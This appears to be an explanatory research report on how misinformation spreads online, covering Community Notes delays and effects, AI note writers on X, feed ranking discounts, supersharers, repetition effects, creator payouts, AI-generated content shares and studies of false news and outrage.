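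Later figures are only slightly better. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) studied notes from January 2023 to May 2025 and found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. Fortune (2025) reported a much longer average of 14 days for early 2025, citing the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. A few very late notes can raise an average a lot, so the medians are a better guide to the typical delay.

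Waiting for someone to write a note takes up more of the delay than waiting for raters to judge it. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9 percent of these notes.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 2.2 million direct replies to 1,841 misleading posts and found that replies attempting a correction tend to appear before the Community Note. But readers have to open the replies to see these corrections, and no second group has vetted them.

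### What a note changes

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the effect of a visible note on 6,757 posts from March to June 2023. For each post, they built a comparison from posts with similar engagement histories whose proposed notes had stayed hidden. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts, 44.1 percent fewer likes, 21.9 percent fewer replies and 13.5 percent fewer views than the comparison. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 percent for reposts and 5.5 percent for views.

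Dividing the second set of figures by the first shows how much of the engagement the notes could still affect. About 41 percent of the views came after the note, so 59 percent had already happened. For reposts, about three quarters had already happened. The same calculation works for notes of different ages:

| Delay before the note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total | Share of reposts already past |
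|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 72% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 89% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 98% |

The four rows contain equal numbers of posts, but they don't isolate the effect of delay, because posts that get quick notes differ from those that get slow ones. Posts with notes in the last row got 13.6 percent more new views than the comparison posts, perhaps because the notes drew attention to old posts. Under X's 48-hour limit, posts this old would now be leaving the "For You" feed anyway.

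Chuai and colleagues report a larger effect, 62 percent fewer reposts after the note. The two results are compatible because they cover different periods. Chuai and colleagues estimate a reduction of 46 to 55 percent for the months both teams studied, rising to about 70 percent by 2024. They also found that a visible note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

Notes affect sharing far more than viewing, partly because X and Meta do not automatically show a post to fewer people once it has a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). The ranking formula has no term for the note, so a note changes a post's exposure only through how people react. The same review cites evidence that notes make the replies angrier.

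Suppose a false post would reach a million people. Its views fade with a half-life of 6.25 hours, a figure borrowed from reposts, and a note removes 13.5 percent of the views still to come.

| Note appears after | Views already past | Views the note prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 105,000 | 121,000 |
| 8 hours | 588,000 | 56,000 |
| 15.3 hours | 817,000 | 25,000 |

With the median delay, the note prevents 2.5 percent of the views. Slaughter and colleagues measured 5.5 percent, so the example underestimates the effect, probably because real posts keep getting views for longer than steady decay allows. The example would overestimate the effect for an ordinary tweet with a half-life of 79.5 minutes, which would have received more than 99.9 percent of its views by 15.3 hours.

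The table also shows that speed alone has limits. Even when added after one hour, the note prevents only about an eighth of the views, because most people still see the post with the note attached. The note can still help if they read it, but Slaughter and colleagues warn that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first.

Corrections can appear sooner when people repeat a claim. X now automatically attaches a note to other posts that use the same image or link as a post that already has one. A post that repeats a rumour with the same screenshot can therefore get the note immediately, though a new screenshot of the same web page may not match.

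### Can AI write the corrections faster?

On September 2, 2025, X admitted the first AI note writers. These are programs, run by outside developers, that propose notes on posts readers have flagged. People still rate the notes, and the bridging formula still decides which ones appear. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight of these accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of each day's visible notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

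X's own AI writer wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed in June 2026, according to the company's engineers (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The number of notes that X shows each day rose by 86 percent in about a year. On 42 percent of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed a note.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones on the same posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes more favourably, though the gap was smallest on the right. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that X showed 15.8 percent of the AI notes on politics and 5.7 percent of the human ones. The most common complaint was that an AI note was unnecessary,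 as when it corrected a joke.

It is less clear whether AI notes come sooner than human ones. In Li and Bakker's test, two thirds of the human notes on posts with both kinds came first, because X sent a post to AI writers only after enough readers had flagged it. X has since given AI writers with good records access to wider feeds. A post can enter the widest feed after one reader shows doubt, for example by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. In June 2026, X's own AI writer proposed the first surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where both it and someone else wrote one.

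Even the first note written on a post can come late in the post's life. Half of the posts in the widest feed were more than 185 minutes old when they entered it, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes. In the narrowest feed, where readers' doubts are strongest, the median age was about ten hours. Once written, a note still needs raters. R Street found no meaningful difference in the median time between writing and verdict, which was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. By early 2026 both had fallen to about five hours. An AI writer that received a post after three hours, wrote a note at once and waited five hours for raters would match the eight-hour row in the table above, about half the old median delay. This estimate combines separate medians, so the true figure could differ substantially.

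The supply of raters now limits the system. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that people and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent, which implies that total ratings rose only about 3 percent. X's writer is designed around this shortage. It skips posts that few people will see, predicts which drafts raters will reject, and deletes a note after as few as three discouraging ratings. In June, it produced 52 percent of visible notes and used 22 percent of all ratings.

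In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note at a contributor's request and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. At first only contributors with "top writer" status could request a note, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). The R Street Institute argued at the launch that AI drafts would sharply shorten the wait. They could plausibly shorten the time before a first draft exists, but R Street's own later data show that AI authorship does not speed up the rating. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) leaves open whether contributors' suggestions improve the drafts.

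Breaking news is the hardest case for AI writers because they need a published source to cite, and in the first hour there may be none. For this reason, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposes combining human and AI writers, leaves fast-changing events to people. Miller and colleagues likewise report that human notes often do best on rapidly evolving topics. Even a prompt, well-sourced note can fail if raters disagree, as they did over the Los Angeles vote count.

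## Why does posting more pay?

X limits how much one account can gain by posting often. When several posts by the same author compete for places in one user's feed, X multiplies the first post's score by 1, the second's by 0.625 and the third's by 0.4375. The multipliers that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists from the August 2026 code fit a simple rule:

multiplier for the author's nth post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

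Eight equally good posts therefore have about 3.5 times the total score of one. X (2026) says this discount for repeat authors is meant to keep the feed varied. The 2023 code used the same first three multipliers, and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* concluded from them that posting more brings severely diminishing returns. That is true of the first few posts, but the multiplier then settles near 0.25, so each further post adds about a quarter of its full score. Forty equally good posts have 11.5 times the total score of one.

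### Score and exposure

A higher total score doesn't bring exposure in proportion, because each post either makes the cut for the feed or gets nothing.

If the author of the careful explanation of the Los Angeles vote count, which scored 0.156 in the earlier example, had eight posts that good, their scores after the discount would run from 0.156 down to 0.040. If the weakest post in this viewer's feed scores 0.10, one of the eight gets in. If it scores 0.05, four get in, and if it scores 0.03, all eight do. The eight scores add up to 3.5 times the score of a single post in each case, so the total doesn't determine how many places the author gets. In a chronological feed, the author would get eight.

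The discount also resets with each new feed. If a viewer opens X four times in a day and finds two new posts by the author each time, the eight posts have a combined score 4 × 1.625 = 6.5 times that of one post, almost twice what it would be if all eight appeared in one feed. The discount applies to each viewer separately, so an account that posts about eight subjects may reach eight groups of strangers, each of whom sees only the post that suits them, without the discount.

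Other rules work against volume. X keeps only the highest-scoring post from any one conversation, so a long thread can take only one place in the feed. Because of the penalty for similar posts, an account that posts forty versions of the same sentence will also do worse than you would expect from the number of posts.

Data from other platforms also show that those who post more don't always get more exposure. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) found that ranking Facebook publishers by how often they posted gave a different order from ranking them by how often their posts appeared in users' feeds. On Instagram, *Modeling communication asymmetry and content personalization in online social networks* (2023) tracked 110 influencers and found that those who posted more in a month generally, but not always, gained more followers. Part of this link may exist because people whose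 audience is growing have more reason to post.

An account's history can also matter. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text by different authors in custom feeds on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. Authors a feed had not shown before were 27 percentage points less likely to appear in it. None of 304 features of the posts' media and format made a significant difference. Posting often gives an account more chances to build up such a history, though the comparison doesn't show that the favoured authors built theirs that way.

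### Does posting rate or tone matter more?

The best evidence on tone comes from Twitter in February 2023, when 806 Americans recorded both their ranked and their chronological feeds. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses those recordings to compare how many people saw each of 2,667 accounts in the two feeds. The ranked feed gave more visibility to accounts whose tweets more often stirred up conflict, as judged by an AI model, and less to accounts that often linked to outside sites. The largest gain went to accounts that Elon Musk had replied to or retweeted. Follower count made no significant difference.

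News agencies and newspapers post all day but lost much of their reach in ranked feeds, so volume alone evidently did not keep an account visible. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, the Associated Press appeared in 52 people's chronological feeds but only 12 people's ranked feeds.

Efstratiou and colleagues did not include posting rate among their predictors, so their results don't allow a fair comparison of the two explanations. Their baseline was a chronological feed, which already rewards frequent posting, so an account could owe much of its audience to volume and still show no gain from ranking. The evidence is stronger for tone as a predictor of what ranking adds, but none of these studies measured both effects side by side.

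### Most posts come from a few accounts

The median American Twitter user posted twice a month, while the most active 10 percent wrote 80 percent of all tweets by US users, according to Pew Research Center (2019). Tweets that mentioned national politics were even more concentrated. Six percent of US adults with public accounts wrote 73 percent of them, according to a second Pew Research Center (2019) analysis. On TikTok, the most active quarter of users made 98 percent of public videos, according to figures reported by Silicon Canals. The social scientist Lisa Oswald and her colleagues call this the production–consumption gap and describe it in *The Tip of the Iceberg* as consistent across platforms, cultures and years. As a result, readers who take a feed for a sample of public opinion are mostly reading the opinions of people who post a lot.

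Links to low-credibility sources come from a smaller share of users than political posts in general do. In a study of Twitter users during the 2016 US election by Nir Grinberg and colleagues, about 0.1 percent of the users shared nearly 80 percent of these links. Researchers called these people supersharers, and some suspected that they used software to post.

Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to US voter records and collected the political links those voters shared from August to November 2020. They found that 2,107 people, or 0.3 percent, shared 80 percent of the links to low-credibility sources. Sharing of other political links was also concentrated, but less so, with about five times as many people (11,199) sharing 80 percent of them.

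The average supersharer was 58 years old. Of the supersharers, 59 percent were women and about 64 percent were registered Republicans. They posted at the same hours as everyone else, and at most 7.1 percent of them could have been bots. Three quarters of their tweets were retweets, which take one or two taps. They shared 15.9 political links a day, compared with 0.3 for the average person in the study, but only 2.8 of their links went to low-credibility sources.

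About 5.2 percent of the voters followed at least one supersharer directly. For the average follower, supersharers supplied 24.4 percent of the low-credibility links available from the accounts they followed, and 11.3 percent of followers had no other source of such links among those accounts. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues did not have the ranked feeds, so these figures describe what followers could have seen. The study is also limited to voters who could be matched to public records, and it covers only Twitter before Musk bought it. Supersharers' motives remain unknown.

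Another kind of account gets its influence from other people's sharing. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* found that ten accounts originated more than 34 percent of the low-credibility content that circulated over eight months, and 1,000 accounts originated more than 70 percent. Superspreaders like these write posts that thousands of people repeat, some of whom may be supersharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues recommend trying limits on retweeting, which would restrain supersharers. Researchers have also tested a feed that demotes the heaviest posters, and some lawmakers have considered limits on volume.

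### Repetition makes claims more believable

Posting more works partly because, up to a point, readers are more likely to believe a claim they have already seen. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up each time, and the students rated these as increasingly likely to be true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

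*The Truth About the Truth* (2010), by Alice Dechêne and colleagues, pooled experiments on whether repetition makes statements seem truer. People rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones (0.49). The difference was 0.39 when the experiments compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. At 0.49, the typical repeated statement would seem truer than about 69 percent of new ones. An increase of this size more often makes people less doubtful of a claim than it makes disbelievers believe it.

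Most of these experiments used trivia. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand tested false headlines from the 2016 election in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018). People rated a headline as more accurate if they had seen it once before, even a week earlier. This happened even with headlines labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. It did not happen with "The earth is a perfect square", so a claim needs some plausibility to benefit from repetition.

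The first repetition of a claim increases belief in it the most. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2021). Belief kept rising with repetition, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Someone trying to spread a claim therefore gains more by reaching many people two or three times than by reaching fewer people thirty times. Several accounts can do this by reposting one another, without any of them triggering the repeat-author discount.

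Fact-checkers can't keep pace with people who post in volume. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The remark became known as Brandolini's law, though the ratio is not a measured one. Suppose someone writes forty doubtful posts in a day, spending two minutes on each, or 80 minutes in all. A fact-checker who needs three hours for each claim would take 120 hours, or fifteen working days, to check them. Checking takes longer because the checker has to find sources, which the person posting doesn't need, and often has to wait for an official to answer the phone.

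The ratio is much lower for repeated claims because one check can serve every copy, as when X reuses a Community Note. Forty new claims take more work to check than one claim posted forty times, even though repetition makes people more likely to believe the single claim.

### How platforms pay people who post

Payment gives people another reason to post often. The four largest programmes use different formulas, which the companies often revise, so the table gives each rule with its date.

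| Programme | What earns money | Main entry requirements |
|---|---|---|
| X revenue sharing (revised November 2024) | Engagement from paying X subscribers | A paid subscription, 500 followers who also subscribe, and 5 million views in three months |
| YouTube, long videos (2025) | 55 percent of revenue from ads on the video | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days |
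| YouTube Shorts (2025) | 45 percent of the creator's share of a common pool, divided by views | The same |
| Facebook Content Monetization (launched October 2024) | The performance of videos, photos and text posts, by a formula that Meta does not publish | By invitation at first |
| TikTok Creator Rewards (launched March 2024) | Qualified views of original videos longer than a minute, at a rate that depends on originality, viewing time, search demand and engagement | 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days |

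X first paid creators in July 2023 for the ads that appeared among the replies to their posts, which made it profitable to provoke replies. In 2024, X stopped tying payments to ads, but it still counts engagement.

The entry requirements reward volume even before an account earns any money. An account whose posts average 2,000 views needs 2,500 posts, or about 28 a day, to reach the 5 million views X requires in three months. An account that averages 50,000 views needs just over one post a day.

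Once an account qualifies for payouts, the choice between quality and quantity depends on views per hour of work. Suppose a well-researched video takes 20 hours and gets 100,000 views, while a quickly assembled one takes an hour and gets 10,000. Twenty quick videos take the same time as the well-researched one and earn twice as much, even though each gets only a tenth of the views. TikTok's minimum length and originality bonus make quick videos take more work, so this strategy is less attractive than it would be if payouts depended on views alone.

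X has one rule that ties payment to accuracy. In October 2023 Musk announced that posts corrected by a Community Note would no longer earn a share of revenue. The rule applies even if the note appears too late to reduce the post's reach. But X shows only about a tenth of proposed notes, so most misleading posts lose no revenue.

The evidence that payouts cause mass posting or invented stories comes mainly from reporters' interviews with people who do it. In August 2024 the technology site 404 Media traced many of the strange AI-generated images on Facebook to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines earning money from Meta's bonus programme, and to online teachers who sold courses in how to do it. In October 2024 the BBC interviewed X users who said they earned from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for posts that included election misinformation and AI-generated images. They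 worked in groups, reposting one another to increase engagement.

These accounts show that some people post false material for the money, but not how many others would have posted it without payment. The supersharers of 2020 received no payouts from Twitter, and Efstratiou and colleagues found that the ranked feed favoured conflict five months before X began paying. Payment probably makes the most difference where people have no other interest in the subject, as with a business in another country that makes images for American pensioners.

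### How much AI-generated content is there?

AI tools make posts easier to produce, and the amount of AI-generated text has grown quickly. Estimates of its share differ, mostly because researchers count different things.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used AI-writing detectors to examine 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They corrected the totals for the detectors' errors, estimating false alarms from pages that predate ChatGPT and misses from texts of known origin. They concluded that about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in 2023 and 2024.

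Much of this text is on sites that hardly anyone links to. Among the least connected sites, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent among the best connected. The two least connected groups accounted for 79 percent of the growth. These figures count pages regardless of how many people read them, so the 24 percent of pages with AI text could be a much smaller share of what people see.

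The share is higher among new articles. The marketing firm Graphite found that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles by late 2024, and that the share then stayed roughly level until early 2026. This fits with the continued rise that Visokay and colleagues measured, because the AI share of all pages grows as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. Newspapers use much less AI text. An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in about 9 percent, mostly in small local outlets.

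Estimates of how much social media content is AI-generated vary by platform and year. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and roughly 40 percent of the articles on Medium and Quora. The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in late 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21 percent, were AI-generated. One account with no viewing history is a small sample of what people see on YouTube.

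Estimates of how many LinkedIn posts are AI-generated are uncertain. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran a detector on 995,629 posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. It labeled 23.2 percent of them "AI-generated", its highest category. It also gave that label to 6.6 percent of posts from 2012 to 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. If it still mislabels human posts at that rate, at least 18 percent of the recent posts were AI-generated. Wu and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than 40 percent of LinkedIn's long posts are AI-generated.

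### Does AI-written content get more engagement?

Wu and colleagues scored every post from 0 to 1 on how heavily AI had shaped it, and compared each author's posts with one another. A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5 percent more reactions and comments. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92 percent of this small gain. AI-assisted posts were longer, which explained most of the gain. They also contained fewer links, and on LinkedIn a post with a link got 17 percent less engagement than the same author's posts without one.

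The missing links matter for accuracy because a link lets a reader check a claim. Efstratiou and colleagues had found the same penalty on Twitter. According to Antipov, X's August 2026 formula gives a predicted click on an outside link a weight of only 0.2. Writers who want reach therefore have a reason to leave out links to sources, whether or not they use AI.

Wu and colleagues split each author's posting history in half and found that those who used more AI in the second half gained more from posting more often than from higher engagement per post. They posted 10.7 percent more often and got 5.6 percent more engagement per post, which together comes to about 17 percent more total engagement. By the same calculation, total engagement fell about 2 percent for authors who used less AI and about 4 percent for those whose use barely changed.

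These findings don't prove that AI caused the gains. Someone who decides to take LinkedIn seriously may post more, write longer posts and start using AI in the same month. The study also measured only engagement, so the extra posts could be better or worse in quality than the old ones.

### Rules against repetitive and unoriginal posts

Platforms have responded mostly by withdrawing payment and reach from mass-produced posts. In July 2025 YouTube changed the name of its rule on "repetitious" content to "inauthentic" content and clarified that mass-produced videos can't earn ad revenue. AI-made videos can still qualify if they are original. The same month, Meta said that accounts which repeatedly reuse other people's work would lose distribution and, temporarily, access to payments. It reported removing about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators in the first half of 2025,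 and acting against some 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. The Chinese platform Xiaohongshu deleted 600,000 low-quality AI-generated posts, according to its mid-2025 report, cited in *The Impact of Gratifications on Fake News Sharing*. LinkedIn now lets users report careless AI content, commonly called "slop".

Removal counts show that a company is enforcing a rule, but outsiders can't tell whether the rule works because the companies have not published how much such content people saw before and after. Labels are not much help either. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of 10,722 posts, found that newer posts carry AI labels more often and that the rate on YouTube jumped in the third quarter of 2026, soon after YouTube introduced a new detection system. The increase could come from more AI content, better detection or more creators labelling their own work.

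Many platforms say they demote posts that beg for engagement, such as "Comment TRUST and I'll send it to you". Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn posts asking for comments got about 60 percent more comments than the same author's other posts, and that posts asking for shares or follows also got more engagement. This suggests indirectly that any penalty LinkedIn applies is too small to cancel the gain from asking. AI-assisted posts included such requests more often.

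### A model of creators competing for attention

Rules like these are meant to reduce the reward for tricks. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), by Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, shows that this can have an unwelcome effect. In its model, each creator makes one post and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as a misleading headline. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Readers value quality, dislike tricks, and skip any post whose tricks outweigh its quality. The platform recommends the most engaging post that the reader won't skip.

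In a simplified case, two creators compete for a reader worth 1 unit of money. One unit of quality costs 1, and each unit of tricks annoys the reader as much as a unit of quality pleases them. Tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement, so both creators use as many as the reader will accept, which is one unit for every unit of quality. Better posts therefore contain more tricks. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier found the same positive relationship between quality and tricks in a set of real tweets.

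Each creator has to guess what the other will spend. In equilibrium, both spend a random amount between 0 and 1, and the higher spender wins. The winner spends two thirds of a unit on average. If tricks cost a fifth as much as quality, that budget buys 0.56 units of quality along with the matching tricks. If a new rule makes tricks cost four fifths as much as quality, it buys only 0.37, because creators still need the tricks to win and spend money on them that would have gone into quality.

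In both cases the tricks cancel out the quality, and the reader gains nothing. Suppose instead that readers get a little value from even the plainest post. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would have no reason to add tricks, and readers would keep that value. If it ranked posts by engagement, creators would add tricks until that value was gone. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier prove that ranking by engagement can leave readers worse off than random recommendations. Ranking by quality would avoid the problem, but the platform would need a way to measure quality.

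The result depends on tricks being an easier way to win than quality. If a rule made tricks harder than quality, or a platform could detect and remove them, creators would stop using them and readers would benefit. The model treats quality as a single number, so it doesn't distinguish a true post from an entertaining one. It also limits each creator to one post, so it leaves out the option of posting many times.

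## Do false, angry or oversimplified posts travel further than careful ones?

In the model of competing creators, creators gain from misleading posts because such posts draw more engagement. The best-known evidence that falsehood has this effect comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral collected about 126,000 rumour cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people. A cascade is one original tweet and all its retweets, so if ten people independently tweet the same rumour, it has ten cascades, even if nobody retweets them.

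Vosoughi and colleagues decided which rumours were true using the verdicts of six fact-checking sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed on 95 to 98 percent of the rumours. They found the cascades by searching for replies that linked to one of these sites, tracing each reply back to the tweet it answered, and collecting that tweet's retweets.

Cascades of true rumours rarely involved more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1 percent of false cascades routinely involved between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and the gap between true and false was widest for politics. People were 70 percent more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one in a model that controlled for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Those who spread false rumours had fewer followers and tweeted less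 than those who spread true ones, so large accounts don't explain the difference. Removing automated accounts from the data did not change the result.

Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that false rumours may spread further than true ones because they are more novel. False rumours were less like the tweets people had seen in the 60 days before retweeting, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The study does not show that novelty causes people to retweet.

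### What the Twitter sample leaves out

Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so accurate reports that nobody questioned could not enter the sample. The study therefore compares false rumours with doubtful-sounding claims that turned out to be true. To test whether the fact-checkers' choices had distorted the result, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered. The results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection program had selected these cascades, so the second sample is still weak evidence about ordinary news.

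Cascade size is also an imperfect measure of reach because it counts people who tweeted or retweeted, not people who saw the post. It also treats each cascade separately, so a true story that thousands of people post independently can reach more readers than a false one with a single huge cascade. In this sample, true rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues discuss that result in a note but consider it inconclusive because the study was smaller and predates much of the growth in false news.

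### Are false cascades different or just bigger?

The study's most quoted claim is that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". These findings overlap, because a cascade with more people in it usually also runs deeper and wider. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of the same size, and most of the structural differences vanished. The same method still found differences between cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, so it can detect them where they exist. Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in infectiousness, which is how readily each person who shares a post prompts others to share it.

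In a standard model of spreading, a 70 percent difference in infectiousness can more than triple the average size of a cascade. Suppose each person who shares a true rumour prompts an average of 0.5 others to share it. The average cascade then involves 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 people. If a false rumour is 70 percent more infectious, each sharer prompts 0.85 others and the average cascade involves 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 6.7 people. The ratio of false to true sharers grows with each retweet, and at the tenth retweet in a chain the false rumour has on average 1.7¹⁰, or about 200, times as many sharers.

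Cascades of the same size still look alike in this model. A three-person cascade can be a chain, in which B shares A's post and C shares it from B, or a fan, in which B and C both share it directly from A. If the number of people each sharer prompts to share follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of independent events, two thirds of three-person cascades are chains, whether each sharer prompts an average of 0.5 people or 0.85.

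The 2018 study still shows that false cascades in its sample were larger, and probably faster for the same reason. Its findings about depth add little and are the least certain. Twitter credited every retweet to the original poster, so researchers had to infer who had retweeted from whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), larger cascades leave more room for error in these reconstructions.

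### Total reach, engagement rates and one user's posts

People often cite the Twitter study to answer three separate questions: how much attention false material gets in total, how strongly people react to it per view or follower, and whether the same person gets more reactions for a dubious link than for a sound one.

The answer can depend on how engagement is measured. Suppose a newspaper's article gets a million views and 10,000 reactions, and a fringe site's article gets 50,000 views and 1,000 reactions. The newspaper has ten times the total engagement, but the fringe site has twice as many reactions per view. Someone who shares both articles might get about the same number of likes for each, such as 10 for one and 11 for the other.

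Reliable sources have a much larger total reach. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) examined posts on X about the 2024 US election and found that those linking to low-credibility sources got, on average, about a third as many views as those linking to mainstream outlets, with a margin of error from roughly a fifth to a half. The comparison doesn't adjust for followers, and mainstream outlets have very large accounts, so it can't show which kind of post X's ranking favours.

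*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* (2018), a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found only 4,888 shares of links to known fake stories among 60 million tweets, or about one tweet in 12,000. But each fake story was shared 27.3 times on average, compared with 7.1 for each article debunking one. The count relied on a list of fake stories that may have missed many, and debunking articles are a narrow sample of accurate news.

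Low-credibility sources often get high engagement per follower. Li and Gao cite a 2021 study by Laura Edelson and colleagues, which found that misinformation sources on Facebook drew disproportionate engagement for the size of their following. *News packaging during a pandemic* describes a similar pattern in Norway, where hyperpartisan news pages had fewer but much more active followers than mainstream ones. These rates partly reflect who follows each page, since a national newspaper has many casual followers, while few people follow a hyperpartisan page unless they care about its cause. Hyperpartisan pages can also publish accurate stories.

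Answering the third question, about one user's posts, requires comparing posts that have the same audience. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected nearly 11 million posts with news links, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated the quality of each news site from 0 to 1 by combining judgments from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so differences in users' follower counts or writing skill could not affect the result.

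On all seven platforms, users got more likes and reshares when they linked to lower-quality sites. A user's links to the worst sites got about 7 percent more engagement than the same user's links to the best. The relationship was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so engagement-based ranking can't be the only cause. Readers' tastes probably matter as well.

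On X, the only one of the seven platforms with data on views, the link between low quality and views was a fifth as strong as the link with engagement, so the extra reactions brought relatively few extra views. Much of the difference in engagement came from weak engagement with well-known outlets, such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and less from unusual success by dubious sites. Paywalls did not explain this difference. Higher-quality links still got more engagement in total because people posted many more of them.

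The 7 percent figure is a better guide to everyday posts than the 70 percent from the Twitter study, because it covers news links in general instead of disputed rumours. But like any measure based on source ratings, it could miss part of the effect of falsehood. A user's low-quality links may also be about more exciting subjects than their other links. The study behind the 7 percent figure leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about people who only share one kind of source.

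Mosleh and colleagues found that news got more engagement when it leaned the same way politically as most of the news on the platform, with no general advantage for either the left or the right.

### Does anger help a false post more than a true one?

Moral outrage is a mixture of anger and disgust at something a person considers wrong. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues studied it in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), using American data from about 1.06 million Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments. They classified links by the credibility of the source.

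Low-credibility sources drew more outrage than trustworthy ones on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were on average 1.86 times as high for low-credibility sources. If 20 percent of replies to trustworthy links expressed outrage, about 32 percent of replies to low-credibility links would. The difference persisted when McLoughlin and colleagues compared links posted by the same users.

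Tweets that drew outrage also got several times as many shares, whether they linked to low-credibility or trustworthy sources. The association was stronger for low-credibility sources in two of the three Twitter datasets and for trustworthy sources in the third. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because widely shared tweets also get more replies, which makes an angry reply more likely.

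The experiments avoid this problem. McLoughlin and colleagues showed 730 people 20 headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged true or false, half chosen to provoke outrage and half not. People rated themselves more likely to share the outrage-provoking ones, by an estimated 0.25 (95 percent interval: 0.09 to 0.40), and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines. In the other experiment, 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate, and outrage had no detectable effect on their ability to tell true from false.

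Outrage therefore seems to help true posts as much as false ones. Low-credibility sources benefit more overall because they provoke more of it. Writers who invent facts have an advantage here because they can always make them outrageous. Health misinformation also tends to appeal to emotion. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement by the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in misinformation than in factual material.

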